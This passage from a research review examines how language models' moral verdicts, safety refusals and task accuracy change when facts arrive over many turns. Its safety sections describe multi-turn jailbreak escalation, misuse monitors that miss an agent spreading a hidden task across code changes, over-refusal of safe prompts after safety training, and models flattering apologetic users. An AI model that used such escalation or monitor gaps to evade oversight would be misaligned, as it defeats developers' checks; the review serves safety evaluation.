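Across the 100 posts, the early segments mostly favour the poster or nobody. Even for the 14 posters who were at fault, most of the evidence against them comes later, so a model that follows the evidence should have little reason to blame them at first and more reason as the story goes on.

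Models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they talked to the poster than when they read the segments passively. The gap was widest early on. The larger models closed much of it as the evidence came in, while the smaller ones tended to keep favoring the poster. In one post, a brewery employee takes damaged cans home against the boss's orders. Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, started at a probability of 1 that the employee was at fault, fell to 0 while the employee gave background, and returned to 1 as the employee admitted more. The smaller Llama 3 8B started at 0.44 and never went above 0.15 after that.

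By the last turn, talking to the poster had made the models less accurate on the 14 posts where the poster was at fault and more accurate on the other 86. With the two groups weighted equally, accuracy fell clearly for only two models, Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B. These were the third and second largest of the seven, so the improvement with size is not steady. Even Llama 3 70B, the largest, ended its conversations with blameworthy posters by giving an average probability of 0.36 to 0.51 that the poster was at fault, depending on the poster's tone. The researchers ran five conversations per post in each tone, but the results for blameworthy posters still rest on only 14 posts.

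The simulated poster was neutral, apologetic or defensive. Tone made no clear difference to the balanced final verdicts, but it did change the replies. The models talked apologetic posters out of blaming themselves in 6% to 20% of turns, and did something similar in at most 5% of turns with neutral or defensive posters. In one conversation, a poster apologised for texting someone in the middle of the night, and Llama 3 3B replied that the poster had done nothing wrong. The probability it gave to the poster being at fault fell from 0.46 before that exchange to 0.25 at the end. The reassurance may have contributed to the drop, but the poster also kept adding facts, so the transcript doesn't show whether it did.

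### What else differs between the two versions

The model's own replies are only one of the differences between the passive version, where it reads the facts, and the active version, where it talks with a simulated poster. Under the passive system prompt, the model must judge someone and answer only A or B, while the active prompt calls for a conversation. The facts are also worded differently, and a defensive poster adds complaints and excuses that the plain segments lack. The simulated poster also reacts to what the model says.

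In the active version, facts also came up a turn or two away from their intended place 3% of the time with Qwen models and 15% of the time with Llama models. The program ended a conversation early if, after the first few turns, the poster wrote something like "what do you think". Any conversation that stopped early would have lost facts from the end, where the evidence against blameworthy posters is concentrated. That alone could make the model look biased toward the poster.

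A third version would separate these causes by keeping the active system prompt and the poster's messages from a finished conversation and replacing only the model's replies with "Noted." Any difference in the model's later judgments would then come from the change in its replies.

Another part of *BayesBench* shows that splitting up the evidence can matter even when the replies add no information. Models saw 100 flips of a biased coin and estimated the chance of heads, with "Noted." as the only reply between messages. When Qwen 2.5 3B received one flip per message, its estimates differed from the correct Bayesian ones by an average of 26 percentage points. The error was 15 points with ten flips per message and 18 with all 100 in one message. Samanta and colleagues report that the effect shrinks in larger models and does not appear with the longer story segments. Still, a tester who finds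 a difference between one message and many can't assume that the model's replies caused it.

The researchers also ran a medical version, in which models judged how urgently a patient needed care. The patient described the symptoms accurately, so tone was not a factor. In five of the seven models, talking to the patient lowered the probability given to the correct urgency level by 5 to 17 percentage points. The other two, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3 70B, showed no clear change. This comparison has most of the same weaknesses, but it suggests that conversation can distort judgments even when nobody is looking for approval.

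All seven models come from 2024 families and are small and old by 2026 standards. The results on both tasks hint that larger models are less affected by the format, but the trend is uneven and comes from only two model families, which is not enough to predict how a current model would behave.

### When each step changes the dilemma

In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) gave models 3,302 five-step dilemmas and had them choose between two actions at each step. GPT-4o wrote the dilemmas, and the researchers filtered them by hand. In one, you are short of money and find a wallet full of cash. Then a stranger demands it and promises to return it. Next, someone who claims to be the owner begs for it, but the name on the ID doesn't match. That person then threatens you, and finally a police officer orders you to hand it over.

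The researchers showed models the five steps in three ways: all at once, each one alone, or one at a time with the earlier steps and the model's own earlier choices included. They report that models given everything at once tended to stick rigidly to a single principle, while models given isolated steps made short-term choices centred on care. Models given the history adapted their choices but stayed coherent. The researchers give no figures for this comparison, so the size of the differences is unclear.

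Their figures come from nine models that saw the history. The researchers linked each action to a value and scored how often a model chose that value when it was on offer, from −0.5 (never) to +0.5 (always). Between the first step and the last, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score for fairness rose from 0.03 to 0.18, and GPT-4o's score for liberty rose from −0.23 to −0.16. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from slightly favouring sanctity (0.02) to slightly avoiding it (−0.08). Scores for care changed little, staying between 0.13 and 0.24 in every model. At the last step, the models still favoured most of the values they had favoured at the first.

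These shifts need not be order effects, because each step adds new facts. A sensible adviser might recommend handing your wallet to someone who threatens to hurt you, but not to a stranger who only asks for it. The values available to choose from also change from step to step, so the "fairness" scores at the first and last steps describe different choices.

The story also continues in the same way whatever the model chose. The third step of the wallet dilemma begins with "you" deciding to find the owner yourself, even if the model had just chosen to give the wallet to the stranger. The model may then read a record of its own choice next to a story that contradicts it. The researchers could isolate the effect of the choices by keeping the story fixed and reversing one earlier choice in the record, ideally at a step where the story fits either answer.

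### Ten rounds of argument

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports larger shifts when models debated each other. A model first answered a question by choosing between two opposing statements, then debated it for up to ten rounds with a model that took the other side, and then answered again. The questions came from 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised a safety issue, each run three times.

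GPT-5 changed its answer in 54.7% of cases after the debate. For Claude 4 Sonnet and two open-weight models, the rates were between 24% and 44%. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 with facts and data, GPT-5's rate rose to 72.7%. Noise may explain some of these changes but probably not most of them, because GPT-5's position on a scale from 0 to 100 also moved an average of 29 points away from its first answer.

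Debate and persuasion add arguments that the model had not seen when it first answered. The model could change its answer because it reasonably accepts a good argument or because it gives in to a persistent opponent, and neither would be an order effect. The researchers also chose questions on which the paired models initially disagreed. Those are presumably closer calls than most, so 54.7% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5's moral advice changes in ordinary conversations.

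The model's own replies probably made it less likely to change its answer. Each model began the debate by defending its own view, so the context contained its arguments for the first answer as well as its opponent's arguments against it. GPT-5 still switched sides more often than not. Any commitment created by its earlier replies was usually too weak to prevent a switch, but the experiment can't show how strong it was.

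The same researchers had models read political texts of up to 80,000 words. Between 7% and 27% of the models' answers to political questions changed. The difference between these rates and the debate rates can't be attributed to conversation alone, because the two experiments used different questions and only the debates had an opponent trying to change the model's answer.

### Does it matter whether a model hears another verdict before giving its own?

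Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, come closer to separating the effect of commitment from that of information. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 Reddit conflicts, chosen because commenters disagreed about them. Each model picked one of the forum's five verdicts and explained it. Each debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

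In the simultaneous format, both models give a verdict before either sees the other's, so each has already committed to a position when it reads its opponent's. In the sequential format, one model answers first, and the other reads its verdict and explanation before giving its own.

GPT-4.1 rarely gave up a verdict it had already stated, but it often adopted Claude's if it saw that one first. When the two models answered simultaneously, they agreed in the first round on 66% of the conflicts. GPT-4.1 later changed its verdict on 3% of all conflicts, or about 9% of those on which they had disagreed. When Claude answered first, they agreed in the first round on almost 90% of the conflicts. Assuming they would have agreed on 66% anyway, GPT-4.1 adopted Claude's verdict in about 70% of the remaining conflicts.

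Claude showed the reverse pattern. When both models gave their first verdicts simultaneously, Claude later changed its verdict on 28% of the conflicts, or about 83% of those on which the two had disagreed. When GPT-4.1 answered first, they agreed in the first round only about 40% of the time, compared with 66% when they answered independently. Claude was therefore more likely to differ from GPT-4.1 when it saw GPT-4.1's verdict before giving its own.

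Response order also affected the verdicts in discussions among three models. When GPT-4.1 responded first and Claude last, more than 70% of the verdicts blamed the other party in the story and cleared the narrator, which is the verdict GPT-4.1 usually gives. This effect disappeared when Claude responded second.

To summarise all the debates, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that gives each possible verdict *v* a score:

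score(*v*) = θ + φ + α · *own* + γ₁ · *earlier* + γ₂ · *now*

Here θ is how much the model favours *v* in general, and φ is how well *v* suits the particular conflict. *Own* is 1 if the model gave *v* in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The other two terms count how many times *v* appeared in earlier rounds and how many times another model has already given it in the current round. A higher score means a higher probability. The table converts α and γ₂ into odds ratios.

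| Model | Repeating its own last verdict | Following a verdict from the same round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 5.21 |

A model may repeat a verdict because it judges the conflict the same way each time, whether or not it can see its earlier reply, so the first column can't be read as the effect of that reply. The formula accounts for a model's general preferences and for features of a conflict that affect all models alike, but not for a particular model's tendency to judge a particular conflict the same way. Models also repeat most of their verdicts across separate runs, so high consistency is normal even without memory.

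The comparison of the two formats is better evidence, because it uses the same conflicts and varies when a model sees its opponent's verdict. However, the instructions also describe a different kind of debate in each format, and in the simultaneous one both models may revise their verdicts in the same round. Each debate ran only once, though with 1,000 conflicts chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The safest reading is that having already stated a verdict can strongly affect a model's later verdicts, and that the effect can go in opposite directions in different models. All three models are old, and none of them reasons before answering.

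### Changing only the replies

None of these four studies isolates how a model's own replies affect its moral judgment, though the debate study comes closest. *BayesBench* changes the instructions and the wording of the facts along with the replies, the five-step dilemmas change the facts themselves, and the debates in Geng and colleagues add an opponent's arguments.

Studies outside ethics isolate the effect of a model's earlier replies more cleanly. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model answered a question, received advice, and then chose again, with its first answer either visible or hidden. It changed its answer 17% of the time when it could see the first one and 33% when it couldn't. The advice was the same kind in both conditions, so seeing its first answer made the model more likely to keep it. In *The Cost of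 Conversation* (2026), all six models answered more accurately when their earlier replies were deleted from finished conversations about videos.

Both controls would work for moral questions. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) includes a prompt that asks which of two patients should get a hospital bed and gives the model's "previous answer" on a scale from 1 to 7, which a tester can set to any number. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) introduces MoralLedger, a test that separates the influence of past moral conduct from that of the current dilemma.

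In Nadia's case, a tester could give the barking in one turn and the bereavement in the next, and write the model's reply in between as "report him", "don't report him" or "Noted." The facts, their order and the number of turns would stay the same, so if the final advice differed between the first two versions, the earlier verdict must have caused the difference. If the advice was the same in all three versions but still depended on which fact came last, the cause would be how the model reads the user's messages. The tester should also include replies the model wrote itself, because a one-line verdict may affect its later advice more or less than a careful answer that asks for more information.

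## Do safety decisions change when a request or a danger becomes clear only gradually?

Gradual disclosure is riskier for safety decisions than for moral advice because a model cannot take back help it has already given. A user may pursue a harmful purpose through several requests that each look harmless. Signs that a user is in distress or danger may also emerge only over a long conversation. For example, someone might mention sleepless nights early on, write about saying goodbye to friends fifty messages later, and then ask a question that would seem routine without the earlier messages.

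A model that judges each message separately can miss the danger in both cases. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests conversations about images, concludes from its case studies that refusing turn by turn is not a robust safeguard unless the model considers the whole conversation so far. But even then, the model has to reply without knowing what the user will say later, so early help is not always a mistake. In the earlier lock example, the explanation was reasonable until the user mentioned the former partner.

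People also agree to more when requests grow in steps. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned California housewives to ask a few questions about household soap. Days later they asked to send a team of men to spend two hours listing the products in the house. More than half of the women agreed, compared with 22% of those who received only the large request. This foot-in-the-door effect has held up fairly well. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (2024) found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations across studies that used prosocial requests. The evidence on gradual wrongdoing is much weaker. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), Gino and Bazerman had 76 people approve or reject estimates of the money in jars that held about $10. Each approval earned them money, but they risked a fine if the estimate was badly wrong.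 The estimates rose to $14 gradually over ten rounds for half of them and all at once for the rest. When both groups then saw the same inflated estimates, the gradual group approved 52% and the other group 24%. But Bazerman wrote in 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's co-authors report on their joint papers, that a direct replication did not confirm the result and that he no longer stands by the paper. By contrast, *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* found in four experiments that people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the chance came abruptly than when they had already committed minor corruption.

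### Do models refuse less when a request builds up?

Researchers test this with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get help that a model was trained to refuse. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns around 2,665 harmful aims and tested them on five models. For comparison, they used a program to write single prompts for the same aims. The conversations produced harmful replies more often than the single prompts, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single prompts worked least often, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

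That figure probably exaggerates the effect of gradual disclosure. The single prompts came from a different program, so they differed from the conversations in wording as well as length. The researchers also built the benchmark from conversations that had already worked on a panel of models. And they selected the categories with the lowest single-prompt rates, some of which were presumably low by chance and would have risen if tested again.

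The choice of judge matters even more. On one small DeepSeek model, Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta trained to spot unsafe text, rated 83.3% of the conversations as successful, while GPT-4o-mini rated 26.6% as successful. That 57-point gap is larger than the biggest gap Song and colleagues report between one turn and six. When people checked a sample of the model's replies, they found that Llama Guard had marked 60% of the harmless ones as harmful, and that GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched theirs only 13.4% of the time.

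More turns do not always mean fewer refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn refusal rates for eight models given harmful tasks to carry out as agents, and found an average difference of 6.3 percentage points. Four models refused more in the multi-turn test and four in the single-turn test. The researchers do not treat this as a controlled comparison, because the two tests had separate designs. The extra turns also came from an agent working on its task, whereas in *MultiBreak* a user steered the conversation. The results are compatible with those of *MultiBreak* if the way the user builds up the request matters more than the length of the exchange.

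Short tests may also miss failures that come late. *MUSE* (2026) tested gradual escalation on six models with 200 harmful goals. When the attack succeeded, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first complied fully after 5.8 turns on average, and Gemini 3 Flash after 6.4. CoSafe, an earlier benchmark, stops at three turns. *MUSE*'s averages exclude runs in which the attack failed, so they don't measure how often the models fail.

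### Would the same number of separate tries work as well?

A six-turn conversation gives a model six chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model wrongly complies with an outright request 10% of the time, and a tester makes that request in six separate conversations. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the model complies at least once is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. That is 37 points higher than the rate for a single request, even though the tester disclosed nothing gradually.

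Real attempts are not fully independent, because models refuse some requests almost every time. In Song and colleagues' data on repeated conversations, 38.3% of an older set of scripts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on the first try, and 89.0% succeeded at least once in ten tries. If the tries had been independent, each with a 38.3% chance of success, the ten-try figure would have been 99%. Still, repetition alone added 51 points, a larger gain than six turns produced in any of the categories that Song and colleagues singled out.

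*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five published multi-turn jailbreak methods while holding fixed the number of turns, retries and strategies each could use. Some methods lost much of their advantage, and the ranking changed. The ranking also depended on the judge. Published success rates therefore partly measure how much searching each researcher allowed. However, *MT-JailBench* compares multi-turn methods with one another, and *MultiBreak* compares one conversation with a single prompt. Neither compares a conversation with an equal number of separate single-turn attempts, so neither can show how much of the gap between multi-turn and single-turn success would remain under that comparison. A fair test would use the same harmful aims and the same judge, and would count successes the same way whether the replies came from one conversation or several.

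Seeing everything at once does not reliably make a model more cautious either. *M2S* (2025) found that putting the content of a multi-turn jailbreak into one message often works as well as the original conversation or better, though sometimes it works less well. If these conversations succeeded mainly because they reveal their content in pieces, joining the pieces should usually have led to more refusals. The messages' content and presentation must therefore account for a good part of the effect.

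Gradual disclosure also affects people who mean no harm. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which a user with a harmless purpose either explained it over several turns or stated it at the start. Thirteen of the models ended up giving more information when the explanation was gradual. Several replies can contain more information than one, so the difference may not entirely reflect a change in judgment. The study also found that conversations with a firm refusal on the first turn ended up about as harmful as the others. A malicious user can offer the same innocent explanation, so how much it should count depends partly on whether the timing of a disclosure is evidence of intent.

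### Distress that shows over a long conversation

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. As a conversation grows, the company wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards. The failure in this example occurs because the early disclosure has lost its influence on the later reply, not because the user disclosed the danger too late. OpenAI gave no figure for how often this happens.

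A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that an updated model fell short of the desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often across a range of mental health topics. According to the underlying company figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, desired responses about suicide rose from 77% to 91%, so the share that fell short dropped from 23% to 9%. OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations.

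Those updates were mainly about how the model responds to signs of distress. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals more directly with danger that emerges gradually. The company worked with mental health experts to train the model to use earlier warning signs when interpreting a later request. In simulated long, high-risk conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

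These percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the rates behind them. If they are relative improvements, a 50% rise could take safe responses from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In the first case, the model would still fail four times in ten. The tests use deliberately difficult cases, so the rates would not describe ordinary use, but they would show how often the model still fails on such cases.

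Warning signs can also be spread over separate conversations. OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" to carry these signs from one conversation to another. A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of serious danger, and ChatGPT receives them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time. In tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

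The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false note could lead the model to treat a harmless user as dangerous in a later conversation. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference in everyday chats between replies written with and without the notes. This is reassuring about typical conversations, but a few serious errors would barely change an average over many chats.

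All these figures come from the company's own tests. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* describes further evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health. It also reports that a court has coordinated several cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California.

### Can a monitor catch what builds up?

A developer can add a monitor, a second system that reads the conversation and flags misuse. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested how much it helps to show the monitor more than one message. The study used 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests that looked harmless, and 583 similar tasks with no harmful purpose. The open-weight model Gemma 4 acted as the agent carrying out the requests and also simulated the results of the agent's actions.

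The researchers also checked when each alarm came. They defined a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. An alarm after the window is too late to prevent the harm, while one before it interrupts an agent that has not yet done anything wrong. The table also shows results with Gemma 4 as the monitor, at settings that flag at most 10% of the harmless tasks.

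| What the monitor reads and rates | Harmful tasks caught | First alarm in the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, rating the requests together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, rating the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Relevant quotations from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitor that read the whole conversation missed 4% of tasks, compared with about 22% for the monitor that read only one message. The single-message monitor still did better than one might expect, probably because the agent had read everything before writing that message, so its words and actions already reflected some of the purpose that had built up over the conversation. A filter that read each user request in isolation would not have this advantage.

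Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early. Many were reactions to preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and in one of the 21 cases the researchers inspected, nothing harmful had happened at all. The second monitor's poor timing is partly a result of the scoring. This monitor also rates the user's messages, and it often raised the alarm at the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment. A developer may want a task stopped one message early. The timing scores are also somewhat optimistic, since the researchers chose the best alarm threshold after seeing the results. Setting the threshold beforehand on separate harmless tasks lowered Gemma's scores by about 12 points on average.

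Pramod and colleagues also made versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refuses. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, most of the models used as monitors to rate its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations. The researchers count these as false alarms because the agent never did anything harmful. That makes sense if the monitor's job is to stop the agent, but a company using it to identify malicious users might want to know about the failed attempt.

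### False alarms and other costs

A 10% false-alarm rate is harder to manage in real use, where misuse is rare, than in a benchmark where half the tasks are harmful. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and a company screens 100,000. At the rates in the table, a monitor that reads whole conversations would catch about 96 of the 100 harmful ones, and one that reads single messages would catch 78. Either monitor could also flag up to 9,990 harmless conversations, in which case only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. The company could not reasonably block every flagged conversation, and having people review them all would be expensive and intrusive.

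Rereading also takes a lot of computation. A monitor that reads the whole history at every message of a 70-message conversation reads 2,485 messages instead of 70, though storing intermediate computations can reduce the repeated work. The method that works from quotations calls a model twice for each of the agent's messages, once to extract the quotations and once to rate them. *Defensive M2S* (2026) instead trains monitors on conversations compressed into a single message.

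Giving a monitor more history is not always enough to catch a gradual attack. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that only received more history missed it, and the only one that caught it tracked accumulating suspicious signs. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tests detectors that accumulate a risk score in this way. The researchers set each detector to catch 90% of the risky conversations in their benchmark, then ran it on about 1,000 ordinary multi-turn chats. Two detectors raised no false alarms. A third flagged 11.6% of the chats, or 20.0% when its threshold was set on a paraphrased version of the benchmark. Even the first two might raise false alarms in practice, because the researchers had removed chats containing known unsafe keywords. That probably excluded many of the harmless conversations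 most likely to set off an alarm, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about a murder.

Developers can also train the model itself to resist gradual escalation, with consistency training or other methods. *TRACE* (2026) measured how much one such method increased unnecessary refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Before the training, the model refused 5.5% of a set of safe prompts. At the mildest setting, it refused 12.2%, and multi-turn attacks succeeded 31.3% of the time. With a rival method, the model refused about as many safe prompts, but 59.3% of the attacks succeeded. The strictest setting of the first method lowered the attack success rate only to 23.6%, but the model then refused 47.5% of the safe prompts.

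Larger models may be better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, but they still answer some unsafe requests and refuse some safe ones. In the examples *MTMCS-Bench* examines, only Claude Opus 4.5 consistently refused with a clear reason once a user's unsafe intent became explicit. But in another conversation, it declined to give concrete inspection guidance to a user who had asked only for general safety checks.

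## Why do models do worse when facts come in pieces, and does restating them help?

When a model gives two different verdicts on the same moral case, people may disagree about which one is worse. Arithmetic and programming tasks have right answers, so researchers can use them to test whether a model does worse when it gets the facts in pieces, and more easily find out why.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The paper was first posted in 2025 and won an Outstanding Paper award at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The researchers took about 600 instructions from standard tests in six areas, such as writing Python functions and solving school maths problems. A language model split each instruction into pieces, which the researchers checked and edited. The first piece always states the goal.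 Each later piece adds one detail, and the later pieces make sense in any order.

In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to have 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals the other details one per turn. If the melting comes up last, the obvious answer until then is three hours. Melting removes eight snowballs an hour, so the right answer is five hours, and a model that has already answered three has to correct its answer.

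GPT-4o-mini plays the user and picks the piece that best fits the conversation, such as one that answers a question the tested model has just asked. Nobody tells the tested model that more details are coming. The researchers grade every complete answer and keep the best score from each conversation. This favours the piecemeal version, because a model that gets everything in one message has only one attempt.

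### The same pieces in one message

Laban and colleagues compared the original instruction, its pieces delivered one per turn, and the same pieces listed in a single message. These are GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

| Task | Original instruction | Pieces joined | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
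| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across fifteen models, scores were on average 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces than when models received the original instructions. This is a relative drop, so a fall from 90 to 55 counts about as much as a fall from 15 to 9.

Splitting an instruction also rewords it and might lose information, which alone could lower scores. The joined message tests for this by delivering all the reworded pieces at once. Models scored 95.1% as well on it as on the original, so most of the drop comes from spreading the pieces over several messages. The 95.1% is somewhat inflated because the researchers had discarded instructions whose joined pieces scored below 80% of the original in trial runs. But this filter also helped ensure that the remaining pieces contained everything a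 model needed.

### Lost ability or lost reliability?

The researchers ran each instruction ten times for each way of delivering it. They measured a model's ability on an instruction by its 90th-percentile score, and its unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the instruction came in pieces, ability fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a good run and a bad run of the same instruction about 50 points apart.

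On four of the six tasks, each answer scores either 100 or 0. A model that succeeds in all ten runs has an ability of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it succeeds in only five, its unreliability rises to 100 but its ability is still 100. Preserved ability on these tasks therefore means only that the model still succeeds in a few runs out of ten, which gives users a reason to try again in a new conversation.

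Lowering the temperature does not eliminate the unreliability. In Laban and Hayashi (2025), a more detailed earlier version of the paper, GPT-4o's unreliability at temperature zero was 2.8 points with the original instruction and 29.7 with the pieces, even when the simulated user also ran at temperature zero. Tennant and colleagues also used temperature zero, so their two-turn conversations were probably noisier than their one-message ones.

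### Are two pieces enough?

Laban and colleagues tested two models on 31 instructions, presented in one to eight pieces. Going from one piece to two raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49 points and GPT-4o-mini's from 32 to 45. The researchers conclude that splitting instructions at all makes models unreliable and that splitting them further makes little difference. This fits GPT-4o-mini fairly well, but GPT-4o's unreliability kept rising, to 71 points with eight pieces.

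All 31 instructions contained eight separate details, while a typical instruction in the main experiment had three to five. Each half of a two-piece instruction was therefore still fairly complex, and splitting a simpler request in two may reduce performance less.

### Have newer models improved?

In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban had repeated the test on newer models and found an average drop of 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. According to the article, the new test compared accuracy when the pieces were given separately with accuracy when they were joined in one message. On that basis the original drop would have been about 36% rather than 39%, so the improvement is only about 3 percentage points.

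Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, used the four right-or-wrong tasks and revealed the details in a natural order. GPT-5.2's average still fell from about 91 to 48.5. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, used all six tasks and graded only the final answer. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and GPT-4o lost 19.3. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because the second study includes captions and summaries, where scores start lower and have less room to fall. Within that study, GPT-5.6 Luna lost less than OpenAI's older GPT-4o. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

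### Do models answer too early?

Models often propose a full solution before they have all the facts. Laban and Hayashi found that, on the Python and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model gave its first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. A model that answers early has to guess the missing facts, and later facts may contradict its guesses.

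The simulation may exaggerate this difference because each conversation stops as soon as the model answers correctly. If the researchers measured progress against the number of turns taken, a correct first answer would always fall in the last fifth, which would automatically raise that group's average. Some instructions may also be harder and lead to more early guesses. A better test would prevent the model from answering until it had every piece.

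Liu and colleagues argue that guessing early is a reasonable habit, because chat training rewards helpful replies and often penalises evasive ones, so the model guesses what a typical user would want. Models also ask questions. In a version of the test where models could search documents, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) classified 44.2% of replies as attempted answers and 40.7% as requests for clarification.

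### Do they build on their own wrong answers?

Later answers in a piecemeal conversation tend to be longer, which suggests that models patch their old answers instead of starting again. On three of the four tasks that Laban and Hayashi examined, the first attempt was about as long as an answer to the whole instruction given in one message, but attempts grew longer with each turn. Even correct Python programs from piecemeal conversations were 27% longer than correct programs written from the whole instruction.

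Editing the model's replies provides stronger evidence. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced earlier replies in sharded maths problems with a short placeholder, and accuracy partly recovered. They also had another model check 729 replies that GPT-5.2 gave in real conversations, and it judged that 14.3% carried over an error or an unwanted habit from an earlier reply. In one example, a user asked for a different plotting method, and the new code kept a setting from the old one.

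Li and colleagues ran the larger test, replacing every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged." in 2,973 finished conversations. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, which closed roughly a seventh of the average gap of about 19 points between whole and piecemeal delivery. The effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 22 points on calls to software tools but fell by 13 on Python functions, where earlier code may be worth keeping. On the right-or-wrong tasks, the change corrected 303 of 595 failures but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these answers would have changed in a rerun even without the replacement.

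The test may also understate the harm from the model's replies, because the simulated user wrote its messages in response to them. A message such as "yes, per hour" loses its meaning without the model's question. Even so, the size of the remaining gap suggests that a model's own mistakes are only part of the problem.

### Do they neglect the middle?

In the summary task, the user supplies new documents at every turn and the model cites documents in each summary, so the citations show which turns it draws on. At the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% each for the second and third turns. Laban and Hayashi found that models favoured the first and last turns over the middle ones, though stronger models did so less.

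Neglect of the middle turns cannot explain the recency effect that Tennant and colleagues found with two reasons, since a two-turn conversation has no middle. After two turns, the summaries cited documents from both turns almost equally (48% to 49%). Citations are also only a rough guide to influence, because a model can cite a document without giving it much weight.

### Do they lose track of what currently holds?

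A model may remember everything a user has said and still be wrong about which parts apply now. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) studied conversations in which the user's wishes change, and found that models sometimes treat something the user has dropped as if it still applied.

Liu and colleagues separate the problem into two steps. If *C* is the conversation, *I* is what the user wants and *R* is the reply, then

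*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *I*) · *P*(*I* | *C*),

where the sum runs over everything the user might want. The first factor is how well the model carries out a given request, and the second is how well it works out the request from the conversation. They argue that the second step fails. For example, when a user adds a detail without objecting to the last answer, the model may take this as approval.

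Their results suggest that forgetting is not the main problem. GPT-4o-mini's score rose only from 53.6 to 56.5 with a memory system that retrieved relevant facts, but it rose to 73.9 when a second model rewrote the whole conversation as one clear request.

Liu and colleagues also claim that larger models or better training cannot close the gap, because the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the request, but their own experiment counts against this. By the last turn the user has revealed every piece, and the second model recovers much of the lost performance from the same conversation, with help from rules drawn from earlier failures on similar tasks. *Found in Conversation* (2026) also reports that training can close much of the gap.

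### Restating the facts or starting again

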